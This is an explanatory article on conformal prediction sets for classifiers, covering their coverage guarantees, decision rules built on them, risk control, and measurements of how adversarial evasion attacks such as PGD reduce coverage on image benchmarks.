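# Prediction sets as a safety mechanism for classifiers under adversarial attack

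## What is a prediction set, and what does its guarantee promise?

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of categories, called labels. Most classifiers return a single label. A prediction set is instead a set of candidate labels, which may contain one label, several, or all of them. Conformal prediction is a statistical procedure that turns any classifier's output into prediction sets guaranteed to contain the true label with a probability the user picks in advance, such as 90%. Statisticians call this probability the coverage of the sets and write the target as 1 − α, where α is the miss rate the user will tolerate.

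An attacker can alter a photograph by amounts too small for a person to notice and make an image classifier return a wrong label with high probability. If a prediction set still contained the right label after such an attack, whoever acts on it would at least have the right answer among the options. The ordinary guarantee does not cover such attacks, because they break an assumption it makes about how the data arise. Researchers have proposed repairs, but understanding them requires understanding the ordinary guarantee first.

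Conformal prediction is older than most of the classifiers it is now used with. *Learning by Transduction* (Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik, 1998) described an early form of it. *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World* (Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer, 2005), the first book on the subject, set out the full mathematical framework. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) traces related ideas in statistics back to the 1940s and credits Papadopoulos and colleagues (2002) with split conformal prediction, the version most people use today.

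### Building the set

The original procedure, now known as full conformal prediction, retrains the model once for every candidate label of every new input. For a large neural network that is out of the question. Split conformal prediction trains the model once and then works with its outputs:

1. Train a classifier on one part of the labelled data.
2. Hold out n other labelled examples that the classifier never saw in training. These form the calibration set.
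3. Choose a score, a number that measures how badly a label fits an input (higher means a worse fit), and compute it for each calibration example with its true label.
4. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest and take the one in place ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, where the brackets mean "round up". This is the threshold.
5. For a new input, score every possible label and admit each label whose score is at or below the threshold.

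The simplest score is one minus the classifier's predicted probability for the label. A label with probability 0.9 scores 0.1, and one with probability 0.02 scores 0.98.

For example, a classifier might label photographs as cat, dog, fox or wolf. The user holds out 19 labelled photographs and wants 90% coverage, so α = 0.1. Because ⌈20 × 0.9⌉ = 18, the threshold is the 18th smallest of the 19 scores, here 0.82. The classifier gives a new photograph probabilities of 0.55 for cat, 0.30 for dog, 0.10 for fox and 0.05 for wolf. Subtracting each from 1 gives scores of 0.45, 0.70, 0.90 and 0.95. Only the scores for cat and dog fall below 0.82, so the prediction set is {cat, dog}.

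A threshold of 0.82 admits every label with a predicted probability of at least 0.18. A clear photograph with cat at 0.97 gets the set {cat}, while a blurred one with probabilities 0.28, 0.27, 0.25 and 0.20 gets all four labels. A set with exactly one label is called a singleton. A set can also be empty, but not at this threshold, because the most probable of four labels always has a probability of at least 0.25. If the classifier were much better and the threshold came out at 0.40, a label would need a probability of at least 0.60. The blurred photograph has no such label, so its set would be empty, which counts as a miss.

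Step 2 matters because the classifier has partly memorised its training photographs. If a user scored those instead, the scores would be too low. The threshold would then also be too low, and prediction sets for new photographs would miss the true label more often than α allows.

### Why the true label lands in the set

The proof assumes only one thing about the data, that the n calibration examples and the new example (the input together with its unknown true label) are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable, but exchangeable examples need not be independent. For example, draws without replacement from a fixed pile of photographs are exchangeable, even though a photograph that has come up once cannot come up again. Exchangeability does require every example to have the same distribution.

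The classifier stays fixed once calibration begins, so the same function scores every calibration example and the new one. Applying one fixed function to exchangeable examples gives exchangeable scores. The n calibration scores and the unknown score of the new input's true label are therefore n + 1 exchangeable scores.

Suppose for now that no two scores tie. Every order of the n + 1 scores is equally likely, so when they are sorted from smallest to largest, the new score is equally likely to land in any of the n + 1 places. It lands among the first k with probability k/(n+1), and this happens exactly when it is no larger than the k-th smallest calibration score. Step 5 admits the true label under that same condition, and step 4 sets k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, which makes k/(n+1) at least 1 − α. The set therefore contains the true label with probability at least 1 − α.

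In the animal example, the probability is 18/20, or exactly 90%. The formula uses n + 1 because the new example is ranked along with the n calibration examples. With 20 calibration photographs, a user who used n instead would take the 18th smallest score and get coverage of 18/21, about 86%. The correct formula gives the 19th smallest score and coverage of 19/21, just over 90%.

If no scores are tied, coverage is also at most 1/(n+1) above the target. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that ties can only raise coverage. A very small calibration set can make the output useless, even though the guarantee still holds. With α = 0.1 and eight calibration photographs, the threshold would be the ninth smallest of eight scores. No such score exists, so the procedure sets the threshold to infinity and returns every label for every input. With nine photographs, the threshold is the largest score.

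This argument holds even if the classifier's probabilities are badly wrong, and the distribution of the photographs can have any shape. A poor classifier makes the sets larger. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) gives the extreme case of scores that are pure random noise, where each prediction set is a random sample of the labels, just large enough to reach the target coverage. Coverage alone is therefore no evidence that a classifier is good. We also have to look at the size of the sets and, as the next part explains, at which inputs have sets that miss the true label.

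### An average over inputs

The 90% is an average over all the inputs that might turn up, called marginal coverage. Users easily assume it guarantees more than that. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a population with 90% of people in group A and 10% in group B. If the sets always contain the right answer for group A and never for group B, marginal coverage is 90% and the guarantee still holds.

The same can happen with labels. Suppose one photograph in ten shows a wolf, and the classifier is so poor at recognizing wolves that their true-label scores are higher than those of all the other animals. The threshold then falls near the top of the cat, dog and fox scores, so those three animals get nearly full coverage and wolves get almost none. The guarantee still holds, but the system is a bad one if the wolf is the animal that matters.

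The user can get the same guarantee for each label by calibrating each one separately. The user computes one threshold from the cats in the calibration set, another from the dogs, and so on, and includes a label if its score is at or below that label's threshold. Coverage is then at least 1 − α for every true label. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, explained how a modified version of split conformal prediction achieves this. The method produces larger prediction sets and needs a larger calibration set. If the wolf threshold were 0.97, the first photograph above, where wolf scores 0.95, would now get {cat, dog, wolf}. At α = 0.1, the user needs at least nine wolves in the calibration set, or every prediction set will include wolf. The same method works for groups that the user can recognise from the input, such as age bands.

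Most people would like 90% coverage for each individual input, which is called conditional coverage. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that where inputs vary continuously, no method can provide this in a useful form without further assumptions about the data. They have to exclude trivial solutions, such as a procedure that ignores the photograph and returns all four labels with probability 0.9 and the empty set otherwise. That procedure has exactly 90% coverage for every input but gives no information.

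So in practice people settle for getting closer. One obstacle is that the simple score applies the same cut-off to easy and hard inputs. Suppose a photograph has probabilities of 0.49 for cat and 0.17 for each of the other labels, and that these probabilities are exactly right. At a threshold of 0.82, the set contains only cat. Among photographs like this one, that set contains the true label 49% of the time, compared with 97% for photographs like the clear one, where cat has probability 0.97. The misses are therefore concentrated on the hard photographs, even though the average coverage may well be 90%.

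Romano, Sesia and Candès (2020), in *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage*, proposed a different score to deal with this. Labels are ranked from most to least probable, and each label's score is the sum of the probabilities down to and including its own. For the hard photograph the scores are 0.49, 0.66, 0.83 and 1.00. Calibration works as before, and if the classifier's probabilities were right, the threshold would settle near 0.90. The set would then always include the first three labels, and a random draw would add the fourth about 41% of the time, which brings coverage for photographs of this kind to 90%. For the first photograph, with scores of 0.55, 0.85, 0.95 and 1.00, the set would be {cat, dog} half the time and {cat, dog, fox} the other half. The marginal guarantee holds for this adaptive score as for any other, by the same proof.

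Romano and colleagues compared the two kinds of score on simulated data with ten labels, where they knew the true probabilities. In the slice of inputs with the worst coverage, the older methods, including the single cut-off on probability, fell well short of 90% even with the true probabilities. The adaptive score reached 90% with the true probabilities, came close with a trained support vector classifier, and fell only slightly short with a random forest. Its sets were slightly larger than those of the single cut-off. The simulations suit the method, since Romano and colleagues chose settings in which the average is a poor guide to the individual case, but the arithmetic above makes the mechanism clear enough. The method relies on probabilities that are at least roughly right, which real classifiers may not supply.

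The 90% guarantee is an average over all prediction sets, so singletons can be right less often than that. Suppose that out of 100 photographs, 60 get a singleton and 51 of those are right, while 40 get a larger set and 39 of those contain the true label. Overall coverage is 90%, but only 85% of the singletons are right. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend checking for this by grouping test inputs by set size and computing coverage within each group.

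### An average over calibration sets

The proof also averages over the calibration sets that the user could have collected. In practice, a user calibrates once and then uses that threshold for thousands of inputs. If the calibration photographs were unusually easy, the threshold is too low, and coverage stays below target for as long as the system runs.

The long-run coverage of a system with one fixed calibration set depends on which set was drawn. If the draws are independent and from one source, and the scores have no ties, this coverage follows a Beta(n + 1 − l, l) distribution, where l is (n + 1)α rounded down. Beta distributions are a standard family on the numbers between 0 and 1. One appears here because coverage depends only on the ranks of the scores, and the k-th smallest of n uniform random numbers has a Beta distribution. Exchangeability alone is not enough for this result.

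With n = 1,000 and α = 0.1, l is 100 and the distribution is Beta(901, 100). Its mean is 0.9001 and its standard deviation is about 0.0095, so coverage is between 0.88 and 0.92 for most calibration sets of this size and below 0.90 for slightly under half. Angelopoulos and Bates consider about 1,000 calibration examples enough for most purposes.

With the 19 photographs in the running example, coverage follows a Beta(18, 2) distribution, which has the same mean of 0.90 but a standard deviation of about 0.066. Roughly one calibration set in twelve would give coverage below 80%, and the user could not tell this from the calibration scores alone. The example uses 19 photographs for convenience, but a real system would need a larger calibration set.

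A user can reduce this risk by raising the threshold slightly, which makes the prediction sets a little larger. With 1,000 calibration scores, taking the 913th smallest instead of the 901st leaves less than a 10% chance that long-run coverage falls below 90%. Vovk showed that split conformal prediction controls this kind of variation without any change to the method, whereas coverage for each label needs the separate calibration described above. Full conformal prediction offers no such guarantee in general. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a deliberately contrived score for which coverage given the training data drops to zero with probability close to α.

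### Where an attacker comes in

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes an input at the time of use to mislead the classifier, but does not change the training data, the calibration set or the threshold. For example, an attacker might adjust some of the pixels in a photograph of a cat and submit the result.

Any guarantee against such an attacker needs a limit on the size of the change, since an attacker without one could replace the cat with a photograph of a dog. Defenders therefore assume a perturbation radius r, the largest change they expect the attacker to make. They measure the change with a norm, a rule that turns a list of differences into one length. Two common norms are the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest single difference, and the ℓ2 norm, which is the straight-line distance, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared differences.

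For a picture of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, the list has 3,072 numbers, each between 0 and 1. Suppose one attacker shifts every number by 8/255, or about 0.03, which is hard to see. This change has an ℓ∞ norm of about 0.03 and an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74. Another attacker changes only one pixel, from black to white, which gives an ℓ∞ norm of 1, the largest possible, and an ℓ2 norm of about 1.73. The two changes are almost the same size in the ℓ2 norm, but the second is more than thirty times larger in the ℓ∞ norm. A statement such as "robust up to r = 0.5" is therefore meaningless without the norm and the scale of the pixel values. The radius is also an assumption about the attacker, who may make a larger change.

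Even a small adversarial change to a photograph breaks exchangeability, the assumption behind the coverage proof. The calibration photographs are unaltered, while the attacker uses knowledge of the classifier to choose the new photograph's pixels so that the true label scores badly. Swapping the attacked photograph with a calibration photograph therefore changes the joint distribution, because one position in the list always holds an altered photograph. The new score is no longer equally likely to land in each of the n + 1 places, since the attacker pushes it towards the end of the ranking, past the threshold. In the running example, lowering the predicted probability of cat from 0.55 to just under 0.18 is enough to do this. An adversary who submits only hard photographs, without altering any pixels, also breaks exchangeability. How far coverage falls depends on the attack and the classifier,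 and the theorem gives no lower bound.

Statisticians have methods for handling calibration data that differ from the data in use. If only the mix of inputs has changed, and the user knows how much more or less common each kind of input has become, suitable weights on the calibration scores restore the guarantee. An attacker does not supply that information. For unknown changes, Angelopoulos and Bates report that coverage with equal weights is at least about 1 − α − 2ε, where ε is the total variation distance between the old and new data distributions, which runs from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they do not overlap. At α = 0.1, this bound reaches zero once ε is about 0.45. An attack that slightly alters every photograph can bring ε close to 1 without any visible change, since the altered images may be ones that a camera would practically never produce. Total variation distance depends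 on how much the distributions overlap, regardless of how far apart the images are. A useful guarantee against evasion has to depend on the size of the change to the image, which the perturbation radius limits.

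## Why can a set of labels be safer to act on than a single label?

Suppose a driving system has a classifier that recognises three road signs: speed limit, stop and no parking. The system can drive on or slow down. Driving on carries no penalty at a speed limit or no parking sign but a penalty of 100 at a stop sign, where it may cause a crash. Slowing down carries a penalty of 5 at any sign, for the lost time.

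The classifier gives one sign a probability of 0.80 for speed limit and 0.20 for stop. A system that receives only the top label drives on. If the probabilities are right, one in five such signs is a stop sign, so the expected loss from driving on is 20. With the threshold of 0.82 from the animal example, the prediction set includes every label with a probability of at least 0.18, so it is {speed limit, stop}. A system that receives this set can slow down because the set includes stop.

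### Choosing by the worst case

One way to act on a set is to use the worst-case rule. For each action, the system finds the largest loss that could result if any label in the set were the true one, and it takes the action for which this loss is smallest.

| Prediction set | Worst cost of driving on | Worst cost of slowing down | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| {speed limit} | 0 | 5 | drive on |
| {speed limit, stop} | 100 | 5 | slow down |
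| {speed limit, no parking} | 0 | 5 | drive on |
| {stop} | 100 | 5 | slow down |

The third row shows that a larger set does not always require caution. Either of two signs could be present, but driving on is right for both. An empty set has no worst case, so the designer has to choose an action for it in advance, most obviously slowing down.

The rule guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − α, the actual cost is at most m(C), the highest cost of the chosen action over all labels in the set C. This follows because the true label is in C with at least that probability, and whenever it is, the actual cost cannot exceed m(C). *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (2026) gives the same result as a lemma. The proof uses only coverage, so the guarantee, like coverage, holds for any classifier, and its probability is an average over all signs.

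A single label is a set of size one, and its coverage is the classifier's accuracy. A classifier that is right 92% of the time already meets a 90% target without conformal prediction. Larger sets help when the user needs coverage above the classifier's accuracy, such as 99% from that same classifier. They raise coverage by including more labels where the classifier is unsure.

### What Kiyani and colleagues proved

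The guarantee alone does not show that a set is the best thing to give a cautious agent, meaning the person or system that acts. Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, addressed that question. They work with utility, the opposite of cost, so higher is better. For each input x, their agent chooses an action a(x) and a certificate ν(x), a level of utility it promises to reach. The promise must hold with probability at least 1 − α, averaged over inputs:

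P[u(a(X), Y) ≥ ν(X)] ≥ 1 − α

Subject to that constraint, the agent wants the highest possible average certificate. In finance, this kind of target is called value at risk. Unlike an agent that maximises average utility, this agent gives up some average gain to make bad outcomes rare.

Kiyani and colleagues' first result concerns an agent that sees only the set and knows only its coverage, which is consistent with many data distributions. They prove that, for α below 0.5, the worst-case rule gives the agent the best result it can guarantee across all those distributions.

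The second, more surprising result is that an agent that knew the full distribution of labels for every input could do no better than the worst-case rule applied to a well-chosen set. Given the best possible policy, we can collect, for each input, all the labels for which its action achieves at least the certified utility. The policy achieves that utility with probability at least 1 − α, so the set contains the true label with at least that probability. Since the action achieves at least the certified utility for every label in the set, the worst-case rule certifies at least as much. Conversely, the two-line proof above turns any set with this coverage into a valid policy, so the worst-case rule can't do better than the best policy.

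A well-chosen set need not be the smallest. If the agent plans to drive on, it can include "no parking" in its set without making its decision worse. The standard scores in the previous section don't account for what the agent stands to gain or lose, so sets built from them can lead to worse decisions at the same coverage.

The theory assumes that the agent can specify its utilities and that its action does not change the label. The second assumption holds for a car braking at a road sign but can fail in medicine, where the label may be a patient's outcome and the treatment can change it. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) handles such cases by giving each action its own prediction set.

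Real users do not know the true distribution, so Kiyani and colleagues developed Risk-Averse Calibration (RAC), which uses the classifier's probabilities in place of the true ones and then adjusts a single number on calibration examples until coverage holds. If the data are exchangeable, the guarantee holds for any classifier, though a poor one lowers the certificates.

One test of RAC used chest X-rays with four labels (normal, pneumonia, COVID-19 and lung opacity) and four actions (no action, antibiotics, quarantine and additional testing). A comparison policy, which calibrated the classifier's probabilities and took the action with the highest expected utility, chose no action for more than 60% of the COVID-19 patients. RAC at α = 0.02 chose no action for fewer than 10% of them, and reduced average utility by less than 5%. In a film recommendation task, RAC at α = 0.05 made 75% fewer recommendations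 of films that users had rated 1 or 2, and reduced average utility by 15%.

The X-ray result probably overstates what a user with a good classifier would gain. With the utilities in that experiment, taking no action has the highest expected utility only if the probability of "normal" is above about 54%. The classifier must therefore have rated most of the COVID-19 X-rays as more likely normal than not, and a better classifier would have made fewer such mistakes to prevent. The utilities also came from an AI-assisted procedure, and different utilities would change the comparison.

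### Too cautious, or not cautious enough

The worst-case rule can be too cautious because it ignores how likely each label in the set is. If slowing down had a loss of 30, the rule would still choose it for {speed limit, stop}, since driving past a stop sign has a loss of 100. But if the probability of a stop sign is 0.20, driving on has an average loss of only 20. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) attributes the problem to the format, since a set contains no quantitative estimate of risk.

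An agent that wants the highest average utility does better with calibrated probabilities, meaning that 20% of the signs given a 0.20 probability of being stop signs are stop signs. Kiyani and colleagues accept this, and in both of their experiments the rival policy had the highest average utility. Their case for sets applies to agents that care more about avoiding bad outcomes than about average utility.

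The rule can also be too bold, because it ignores labels outside the set. For {speed limit} the system drives on as if a stop sign were impossible, even though the set may miss the true label in up to 10% of cases. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, replaced the promise about most cases with a bound on average cost. If the set for a given input contains the true label with probability at least 1 − α, the highest possible average cost of an action is

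worst cost inside the set + α × (worst cost outside − worst cost inside)

where the second term drops out if it is negative. The formula describes the least favourable case, in which the worst label inside has probability 1 − α and the worst label outside has probability α.

At α = 0.1, driving on for {speed limit} has a bound of 0 + 0.1 × 100 = 10. Slowing down has a bound of 5, so the system should slow down even for this singleton. Driving on is the better choice only when α is below 0.05. A user who plans to act on singletons should therefore consider the harm of a miss when choosing α.

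Wang and Dobriban applied both rules to the same standard prediction sets for the chest X-rays. With the original penalties for mistakes, the results were nearly identical. When they made the penalty for severe mistakes ten times as large, their rule gave lower actual losses for α of 0.05 and above. They found a similar pattern from about α = 0.03 in a toy driving task built from real street images. Their formula requires coverage for each individual input, which no method can provide in general, so they apply it to sets with marginal coverage and rely on experiments to show that it helps.

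### Acting on singletons and escalating the rest

Many systems can escalate a difficult case to a person. A natural rule is to act on sets with one label and escalate everything else. This is a special case of the worst-case rule. If a correct action has zero loss, escalation has a small loss, and a wrong action has a larger loss than escalation, the worst-case rule acts on every set with one label and escalates every larger set that contains labels that require different actions.

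A wrong singleton is a set that misses the true label, and at most a share α of all sets do that on average. So:

P(singleton and wrong) ≤ P(set misses the true label) ≤ α

At α = 0.1, the system acts on a wrong singleton in at most 10% of all cases, however many labels there are.

As the previous section noted, the error rate among singletons can be higher than α. Dividing both sides by the share of singletons shows how much higher:

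P(wrong, given a singleton) ≤ α / P(singleton)

Suppose 400 out of 1,000 signs get a set with only one label, and 100 of the 1,000 sets miss the true label. If all 100 misses are single-label sets, the error rate reaches its upper bound, and a quarter of the system's actions are based on a wrong label.

*Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) gives an exact error rate for singletons when there are two labels. An empty set always misses the true label and a set with both labels never does, so the error rate among singletons is α minus the share of empty sets, divided by the share of singletons. If α is 0.10, 4% of the sets are empty and 40% are singletons, the rate is (0.10 − 0.04)/0.40, or 15%. With more than two labels, the formula gives an upper bound, since a set of two or more labels can also miss.

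A user can estimate this figure from new inputs without knowing their true labels, by counting empty sets and singletons. The exact formula, however, assumes that the system learns each true label before making the next prediction. With one fixed calibration set, long-run coverage may be above or below target, and Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues point out that earlier work omitted the necessary correction. When they used a simple classifier on data about whether chemicals biodegrade, at most about 40% of the sets were singletons at any setting of α, so a system may have to escalate the rest.

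*Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) argues against using singletons to get more accurate predictions, because conformal prediction does not guarantee their accuracy. The bound above partly addresses this objection, but the user cannot set it in advance because it depends on the share of singletons, which varies with the classifier and the data. If 10% of the prediction sets are singletons, the bound allows all of those singletons to be wrong.

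One response is to produce more singletons at the same coverage, as *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) aims to do. Raising the share of singletons from 40% to 60% would lower the bound on their error rate from 25% to about 17%. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) goes further and calibrates a separate threshold for each action, so that coverage is at least 1 − α among the inputs for which the system takes that action. At α = 0.1, the set would miss the true label for at most 10% of the signs at which the system drives on.

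Calibrating for groups defined by the action taken is harder than calibrating for groups fixed in advance, because changing a threshold changes the sets, and the sets determine the actions. The guarantee requires exchangeable data and a finite list of actions. Compared with RAC on the chest X-rays at α = 0.05, this calibration increased the average set size only from 3.252 to 3.373 labels and reduced critical errors, but it slightly lowered the average certified utility.

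### When some errors cost more than others

Coverage counts every miss equally, so leaving a stop sign out of the set counts the same as leaving out a no parking sign, although only the first can cause a crash. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that lets the user choose a loss for each kind of miss and keeps the average loss at or below α.

Let B be the largest possible loss. The user picks the smallest threshold for which

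(total loss on the n calibration examples + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

B replaces the unknown loss of the new example. If that loss were known, exchangeability would make the new example's expected loss equal to the average over all n + 1 examples. Using B can only raise the threshold, which cannot increase the loss, so the expected loss stays within α. If every miss has a loss of 1, the method reduces to ordinary conformal prediction. With 19 animal photographs and α = 0.1, the condition (misses + 1)/20 ≤ 0.1 allows one miss, so the threshold is the 18th smallest score, as before.

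For the road signs, a user might assign a loss of 1 to a missed stop sign and 0.05 to any other miss, and ask for an average loss of at most 0.01. With 999 calibration signs, the total loss on those signs can be at most 9. That allows 8 missed stop signs and 20 other misses, or no missed stop signs and 180 other misses. The user can also design the sets to include the stop label more readily than other labels, since the method works for any family of sets that grow with the threshold.

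Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on images of gut polyps, where the loss was the fraction of a polyp's pixels that the system failed to mark. With a target loss of 0.1 and 1,000 calibration images, the loss averaged 0.0987 over 1,000 random splits of the data.

The guarantee requires a loss that never rises as the set grows, but the loss from a decision often does. When the set for a speed limit sign grows from {speed limit} to {speed limit, stop}, the driving system slows down and its loss goes from 0 to 5. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that if the loss can rise as the set grows, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum. They suggest replacing the loss at each threshold with the largest loss at that threshold or any higher one. This achieves little for the driving system, because at the highest threshold the set contains every label and the system always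 slows down, so the replacement loss is never below 5. The system could do as well by ignoring the classifier and slowing down at every sign.

*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this repair with one that adjusts the average loss curve instead of each example's loss. The resulting curve is lower, but the method doesn't correct for having a limited number of calibration examples. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) instead bases the guarantee on stability, which roughly means that adding or removing one example changes the result little.

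### Confidence scores and attacked inputs

A simpler design is to keep the single label and act on it only if the classifier's top probability exceeds a cut-off such as 0.9. This idea goes back to C. K. Chow in the 1950s, and it is the best possible way to reject inputs if the probabilities are correct. But the classifier may be right in far fewer than 90% of the cases where its raw score is 0.9.

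Held-out data can fix this. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* recommends selective classification, which uses such data to find a cut-off that achieves a chosen accuracy with high probability. The guarantee comes from calibration, which works for single labels as well as sets. A set also names the alternatives. If a classifier gives "speed limit" a score of 0.80, that score alone doesn't show whether the other 0.20 belongs to "stop" or "no parking", and the right action depends on which it is.

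An attacker can defeat both designs. Suppose small changes to a stop sign raise the classifier's probability for "speed limit" to 0.95. The score passes the cut-off, the ordinary prediction set is {speed limit}, and a car using either design drives on. Calibration does not help because the attack breaks exchangeability.

A robust prediction set keeps its coverage even when an attacker changes the input by up to the perturbation radius r. Randomized smoothing, one way to build such sets, averages the classifier's output over many noisy copies of the input. If the robust set for the altered stop sign is {speed limit, stop}, the system slows down.

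The bounds still hold under attack because their proofs use only coverage. Let C be the robust set for an attacked input. It contains the true label with probability at least 1 − α, so the loss from the worst-case action is at most m(C) with at least that probability, and at most a fraction α of all cases are wrong singletons. Calibrated probabilities have no comparable protection, because the attack changes the probabilities the agent would use to compute its average loss. This strengthens the case for the worst-case rule when an attacker may be present.

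The attacker can still make the bounds less useful. If an attack reduces the share of single-label sets from 40% to 12%, the bound on their error rate rises from 25% to about 83%, although wrong single-label sets remain at most 10% of all cases. The attacker may also choose which inputs to alter, and coverage is only an average. If 50 of 1,000 signs are attacked, the robust sets could miss the true label on all 50 and still have 95% coverage.

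Angelopoulos and colleagues similarly extend conformal risk control to attacks. For each calibration example, the user takes the largest loss that any change within the radius could cause, and chooses the threshold from these losses. The expected loss on a new input is then at most α, even if the attacker finds the worst change. For a neural network, finding that largest loss exactly is usually impractical, because the user would have to check every image within the radius.

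## What happens to ordinary prediction sets under attack?

An attacker who can alter only the input can change the classifier's probabilities but not the threshold. In the running example, the threshold stays at 0.82, so the set still contains every label with a probability of at least 0.18. The table shows four possible attacks on the photograph of the cat.

| Result of the attack | Cat | Dog | Fox | Wolf | Prediction set |
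|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 | {cat, dog} |
| One wrong label dominates | 0.12 | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0.01 | {dog} |
| Two wrong labels lead | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.05 | {dog, fox} |
| Three wrong labels tie | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | {dog, fox, wolf} |
| All labels tie | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | {cat, dog, fox, wolf} |

An attack can shrink the set, enlarge it or leave its size unchanged, and in three of the four cases the set no longer contains the correct label. The set {dog} is wrong but appears confident because it has only one label. The set {dog, fox, wolf} is larger than the original but still excludes "cat".

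Most attacks on classifiers aim to change the top label. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2024) point out in *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* that an attacker facing prediction sets aims instead to exclude the true label. This can be harder. If an attack on an image of a cat gives dog 0.50 and cat 0.35, it fools a system that uses only the top label, but the prediction set is still {cat, dog}, which contains the true label.

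Removing the true label from the set can also be easier than changing the classifier's top label. With a threshold of 0.40, a label needs a probability of at least 0.60 to enter the set. If an attacker lowers the probability of cat from 0.97 to 0.55, cat is still the top label, but the set is empty.

The threshold also limits the size of a set. With the simple score, each label in the set has a probability of at least 1 − t, where t is the threshold. The probabilities add up to 1, so the set has at most 1/(1 − t) labels. A threshold of 0.82 allows five labels, so all four animals fit, but a threshold of 0.40 allows only one. If an accurate classifier has a low threshold, no change to the input can produce a large set. The adaptive score has no such limit. A later section covers attacks designed to enlarge sets.

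### How far coverage falls

In *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction*, Gendler, Weng and colleagues (2022) proposed the first coverage guarantee for prediction sets under evasion attacks and measured how ordinary sets perform under such attacks. One of their datasets was CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. They trained classifiers on 50,000 of these and split the other 10,000 evenly into calibration and test sets, repeating the split 50 times. They left the calibration images clean and attacked every test image.

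The attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly adjusts the pixels in the direction that most increases the classifier's error on the true label. Whenever the total change exceeds the perturbation radius, PGD scales it back. The attacker needs full access to the classifier. On CIFAR-10 the radius was 0.125 in the ℓ2 norm. A change of that size, spread evenly over the image, shifts each colour value by about 0.002, or roughly half a step on the 255-step brightness scale of an ordinary digital image.

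For VGG-19, a standard image-recognition network, prediction sets with a 90% coverage target contained the correct label for 90% of clean images and about 30% of attacked ones. Gendler and colleagues also tested ResNets, another common type of network, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and ImageNet (1,000 classes). They used a radius of 0.25 for ImageNet.

| Dataset | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, attacked | Coverage, attacked |
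|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.94% | 26.7% | 27.27% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.03% | 12.19% | 29.24% |
| ImageNet | 75.69% | 19.59% | 38.02% |

On CIFAR-10, the sets did little better under attack than the top label alone. A classifier with 89.94% accuracy needs very little beyond its top label to reach 90% coverage, so most of its sets probably had one label. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, coverage under attack was 17 to 18 percentage points higher than accuracy. For at least that share of the images, the set contained the right label even though the classifier's first choice was wrong. Coverage under attack still fell far short of the target.

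The VGG-19 result is stranger, because the network's accuracy under the same attack was 54.96%, well above the coverage of about 30%. For at least about a quarter of the images, then, the network ranked the right label first but the prediction set left it out. Gendler and colleagues used the simple score here, and with that score a set that leaves out the top label is empty. Many of the failures were therefore probably empty sets, which a system can at least detect.

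The ordinary sets were about the same size on average on attacked images as on clean ones, so a user who watched only the average would have had little sign that coverage had collapsed. Gendler and colleagues then repaired the guarantee with randomized smoothing, which the next section explains.

### Coverage as the radius grows

Each of these experiments used a single radius. Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*, treat coverage under attack as a function of the radius r:

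γ(r) = P(the set for the attacked input contains the true label)

Here the threshold is fixed, and the attacker may change each input by up to r. An experiment can measure this curve for one attack, but a better attack might lower it. Massena and colleagues therefore calculate a lower limit on coverage that holds for every attack. They count an image as covered only if its true label would stay in the set after the worst possible change within the radius.

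The effect of an attack is easy to bound if the score is Lipschitz, meaning that it can change by at most L times the size of the change to the input. If the attack can change the input by at most r, a true label with a clean score of s has a score of at most s + Lr under attack. The label is certain to stay in the set if s is at most t − Lr, where t is the highest score allowed in the set.

Suppose L is 2 and r is 0.1 in the animal example. The true label is certain to stay in the prediction set under attack if its clean score is at most 0.82 − 0.2 = 0.62. The cat photograph meets this condition with a score of 0.45, but an attack might remove the true label of a photograph with a score of 0.70. If 78% of a large sample of photographs have true-label scores of at most 0.62, coverage under attack is at least about 78%, minus a margin for sampling error. Doubling the radius lowers the cut-off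 to 0.42, so the cat photograph's true label is no longer certain to stay in the set.

The sample must be separate from the calibration set. Earlier lower limits, by Gendler and colleagues and by Zargarbashi and colleagues, were computed from the calibration scores themselves, and Massena and colleagues found that this caused an error similar to overfitting. The error affects those limits but not the coverage that Gendler and colleagues measured.

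The calculation also suggests that the most vulnerable inputs are those whose true label only just qualified for the set. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) reports this pattern for a very different attack, in which peers' answers put pressure on language models. Coverage fell most for questions where the right answer had only just enough probability to enter the set, and the drop shrank steadily as the model's initial confidence in that answer rose. Calibrating each model separately did not restore coverage at a 90% target.

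Coverage rose from 13.4% to 23.6% on the questions where the models started with the least confidence in the right answer. The models were already confidently wrong on most of these, so coverage could not fall much. Peer pressure moved probability away from their own wrong answers, and some of it went to the right one.

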